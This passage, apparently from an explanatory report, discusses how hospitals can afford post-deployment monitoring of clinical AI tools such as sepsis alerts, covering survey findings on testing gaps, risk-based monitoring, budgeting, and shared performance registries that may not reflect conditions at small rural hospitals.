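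Health systems already report a shortage of resources for AI. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Eleven said a lack of money, time, skilled staff or other resources was a main obstacle to their AI plans. Most organisations that had bought AI tools said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated platform or environment for testing. The sample is small, and the obstacles concern AI strategy in general, so the figures do not show what resources monitoring requires.

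Hospitals could match their monitoring effort to the risk. Joyce and colleagues suggest that they could monitor lower-risk tools with simple user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and occasional reviews. That would leave more time for systems that can seriously injure someone. However, the NIST report that Gauci describes warns that user feedback is often biased or too sparse. Users also can't rate an alert that should have appeared but didn't.

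A hospital could also include monitoring in the budget for the system. If it can't spare eight hours a month to check a sepsis alert, it probably doesn't have enough nurses to respond to the alert either. This is a fair test for a wealthy hospital, but a poor one that fails it may have to go without a system that would have helped its patients. Joyce and colleagues warn of a growing divide between hospitals that can manage AI and those that can't.

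Sharing the work of monitoring would help smaller hospitals most. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools and sends each participating organisation a report on its own performance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, the Coalition for Health AI was planning in 2025 a broader, national registry in which health systems would use common measures to report how each model performed locally. The article also said that the FDA lacked the capability to assess how models perform after it authorises them.

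A small hospital could learn from a shared registry that a model has started to fail elsewhere, but it would still need its own checks. The founding members of the coalition's registry include Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic and Stanford Medicine, which have far more staff and data than most hospitals. Their results would reveal little about how a model performs at a rural hospital where the laboratory closes at night and the sepsis alert has no blood count until morning.
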